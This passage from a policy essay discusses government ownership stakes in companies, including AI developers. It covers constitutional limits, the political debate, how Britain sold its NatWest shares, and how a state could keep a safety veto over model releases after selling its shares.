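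When a trial court first ruled against Herron, the law professor Eugene Volokh questioned its reasoning in *Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes* (The Volokh Conspiracy). He saw no difference between temporary and permanent control. His objection is a good one from the point of view of someone who loses a job for speaking out, because the loss is the same whether or not the government plans to give up control. The court's distinction also gives officials a reason to keep calling a stake temporary.

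Today's AI developers would probably fail the test's first condition because their founders set them up under ordinary state law. The Sanders bill comes closer to meeting the test, since it would force some companies to create separate AI businesses, and a 60 percent penalty stake could let the commission elect a majority of the board indefinitely. A court could still find that Congress had bought into the company rather than created it.

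Even if a developer remains private, the Constitution limits what officials can make it do. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. An official who used a release veto to stop a chatbot from criticizing the president would risk breaking that rule.

### The political argument

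Both support for and opposition to government stakes cross party lines. Wilkins and Tucker note that the progressive economist Robert Reich has compared Trump's stakes to Nazism, while some Republican critics of the president call them socialism.

Lincicome (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Will Anyone Stop America's Creeping Socialism?*, argues that the stakes have already begun to cause wasted capital, politicized business decisions, favoritism, coercion and corruption. Granite City is a fair example of a politicized decision. The coercion claim is more complicated, because Commerce pressured Intel before it owned any shares, using grants that Intel was waiting for, and banning stakes would not have removed that leverage.

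DeHaven (2026) of the Cato Institute argues in *Government Ownership Stakes in Companies Becoming Routine Under Trump* that Washington will want to rescue a struggling company to protect its earlier investment. This could matter for AI developers, which spend heavily on computing before they know what a model will earn. A government that had paid $40 billion for a stake would find it hard to refuse another $10 billion if refusing might mean losing the first investment.

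In Lawfare, Klaassen describes the recent stakes as bids for control without an exit strategy, unlike the earlier bailouts. "Control" is too strong for Intel, where Commerce promised most of its votes to the board. The criticism about exit is more convincing, since the Obama administration at least announced that it wanted to sell its carmaker shares as soon as practicable.

Wilkins and Tucker agree that the public had almost no part in the Intel decision, but they want more democratic control over stakes rather than an end to them. Schatz (2026), in *The Trump administration is taking stakes in more companies*, reports that other progressives want future stakes to have better safeguards, coordination and transparency. A Roosevelt Institute report argues that voting seats on boards could make companies deliver on public goals at less cost than grants. Bharat Ramamurti, an economic adviser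 to President Biden, dismissed comparisons with socialism but acknowledged that public money in a company might affect the incentives to regulate it.

It helps to consider separately which forms of ownership share AI's economic gains and which strengthen oversight, as Wu (2026) does in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*. Non-voting shares are enough to share the gains, and the case for using votes as oversight is weaker if the same officials would also control regulation.

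Each side also has to plan for a president it opposes, because a safeguard that depends on the current administration's good judgment will last only until the next one. Mueller reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) that progressives are already considering how to use government stakes for their own goals ahead of the 2028 election.

### Selling the shares

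A law review article by Templin (2021) lists a preference for short holding periods among the norms of government ownership. Selling quickly can be expensive, as the US Treasury found at General Motors, but waiting doesn't guarantee a profit. The British government owned part of NatWest for nearly 17 years and recovered about £35 billion, including dividends and fees, £10.5 billion less than it had put in. It sold its last Lloyds shares in 2017, making about £900 million on a £20.3 billion rescue, according to FStech's *UK government completes exit from NatWest after 17-year bailout* (2025).

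Britain sold its NatWest shares in three main ways:

| Method | Period | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Large sales to investors | 2015, 2018 and 2021 | £5.7 billion |
| Sales back to the bank | 2021 to 2024 | £5.8 billion |
| Gradual sales under a trading plan | 2021 to 2025 | £13.2 billion |

The government also considered a sale to the general public but canceled it in 2024, because the discount needed to attract small investors could have cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

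Selling shares gradually over months or years under a trading plan suits a government that also regulates the company. If officials set the amounts and dates in advance and let a bank carry out the sales, they have less opportunity to sell just before bad news. They should have to pause the plan while a major decision about the company is pending, even though the pause might alert investors.

Selling shares back to the company can also reduce the state's influence quickly. If the state owns 40 of 100 shares and the company buys ten of them, the state has 30 of 90, or 33.3 percent. If the company buys ten from other investors instead, the state's stake rises to 44.4 percent. An agreement should therefore require the state to sell enough shares to offset any buyback from others. However, an AI developer that buys back the state's shares spends cash that it may need for computing or safety work.

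If the state has to sell by a strict deadline, buyers can wait for a lower price. A better default would be to sell a fixed part of the stake each year. With a 10 percent stake, the state could sell 2 percentage points a year for five years. The holder could postpone a sale only by giving Congress a public reason and a new date. The state would still make some sales at bad prices, but officials could no longer keep the stake by doing nothing.

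### Keeping a safety veto after the sale

Private investors' special rights often end when their stake falls below a stated size. Suppose the state owns 10 percent of a developer and can veto the release of models that fail a safety test. If it accepts the same condition, selling its shares could end its veto when the models are most dangerous.

The state can keep its veto after selling its ordinary shares if it first separates the veto from the size of its holding. It could put the veto in a golden share that it keeps, or in a contract that continues after it sells its last ordinary share. It should do this before the first sale, because a company that wants the government out will concede more then than after the last sale. If the state can block decisions only because it owns a large fraction of the votes, it has no separate veto right to preserve and should negotiate a written one before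 selling.

Selling the other shares would also remove much of the conflict between owning and regulating, because a refusal would no longer reduce the value of the government's investment. Officials might then refuse too often, since the company would bear the whole loss. Giving the company a right to appeal would limit this.

The veto should also end at some point, preferably when Congress gives an agency the same power over every developer, with a review every few years in case that never happens. A calendar date like the ones at U.S. Steel is a poor fit because nobody knows what models will be able to do in 2035. If the state had also appointed a director, that seat could end when the state sells its shares, as long as the state kept the right to see test results.

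### Recognizing a permanent stake

Long ownership does not reliably show that a government is unwilling to sell. Britain kept NatWest shares long after the financial crisis, and ministers acknowledged in a statement reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2025) that the rescue's original purpose had "long been achieved." But the government was selling its stake, which fell from 38 percent in December 2023 to less than 1 percent in May 2025.

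Fannie Mae looks much more like a permanent case, even though courts called the government's control temporary. The takeover had no end date and no conditions that would end it automatically. Within about ten years, Fannie Mae had paid the Treasury some $151 billion, more than the roughly $116 billion it had received in support, so the government could not explain its continued control by a need to get its money back.

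At other companies, a stake is probably becoming permanent if the government has achieved its stated purpose but names a new one instead of selling. It is also a bad sign if the budget starts to depend on the dividends, or if the government buys more shares to keep its percentage from falling. The Sanders fund would be permanent by design, because it would pay households every year and receive new shares whenever a company issued stock.

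Intel will be an early test of whether government stakes are temporary. Commerce has been free to sell since August 2026, and in November its Intel stake was worth well over twice the $8.9 billion the government had agreed to pay, so recovering the taxpayers' money is no longer a reason to hold the shares. If Commerce still has all of them in a few years and hasn't said what would make it sell, other companies negotiating a government stake should assume it will be permanent.
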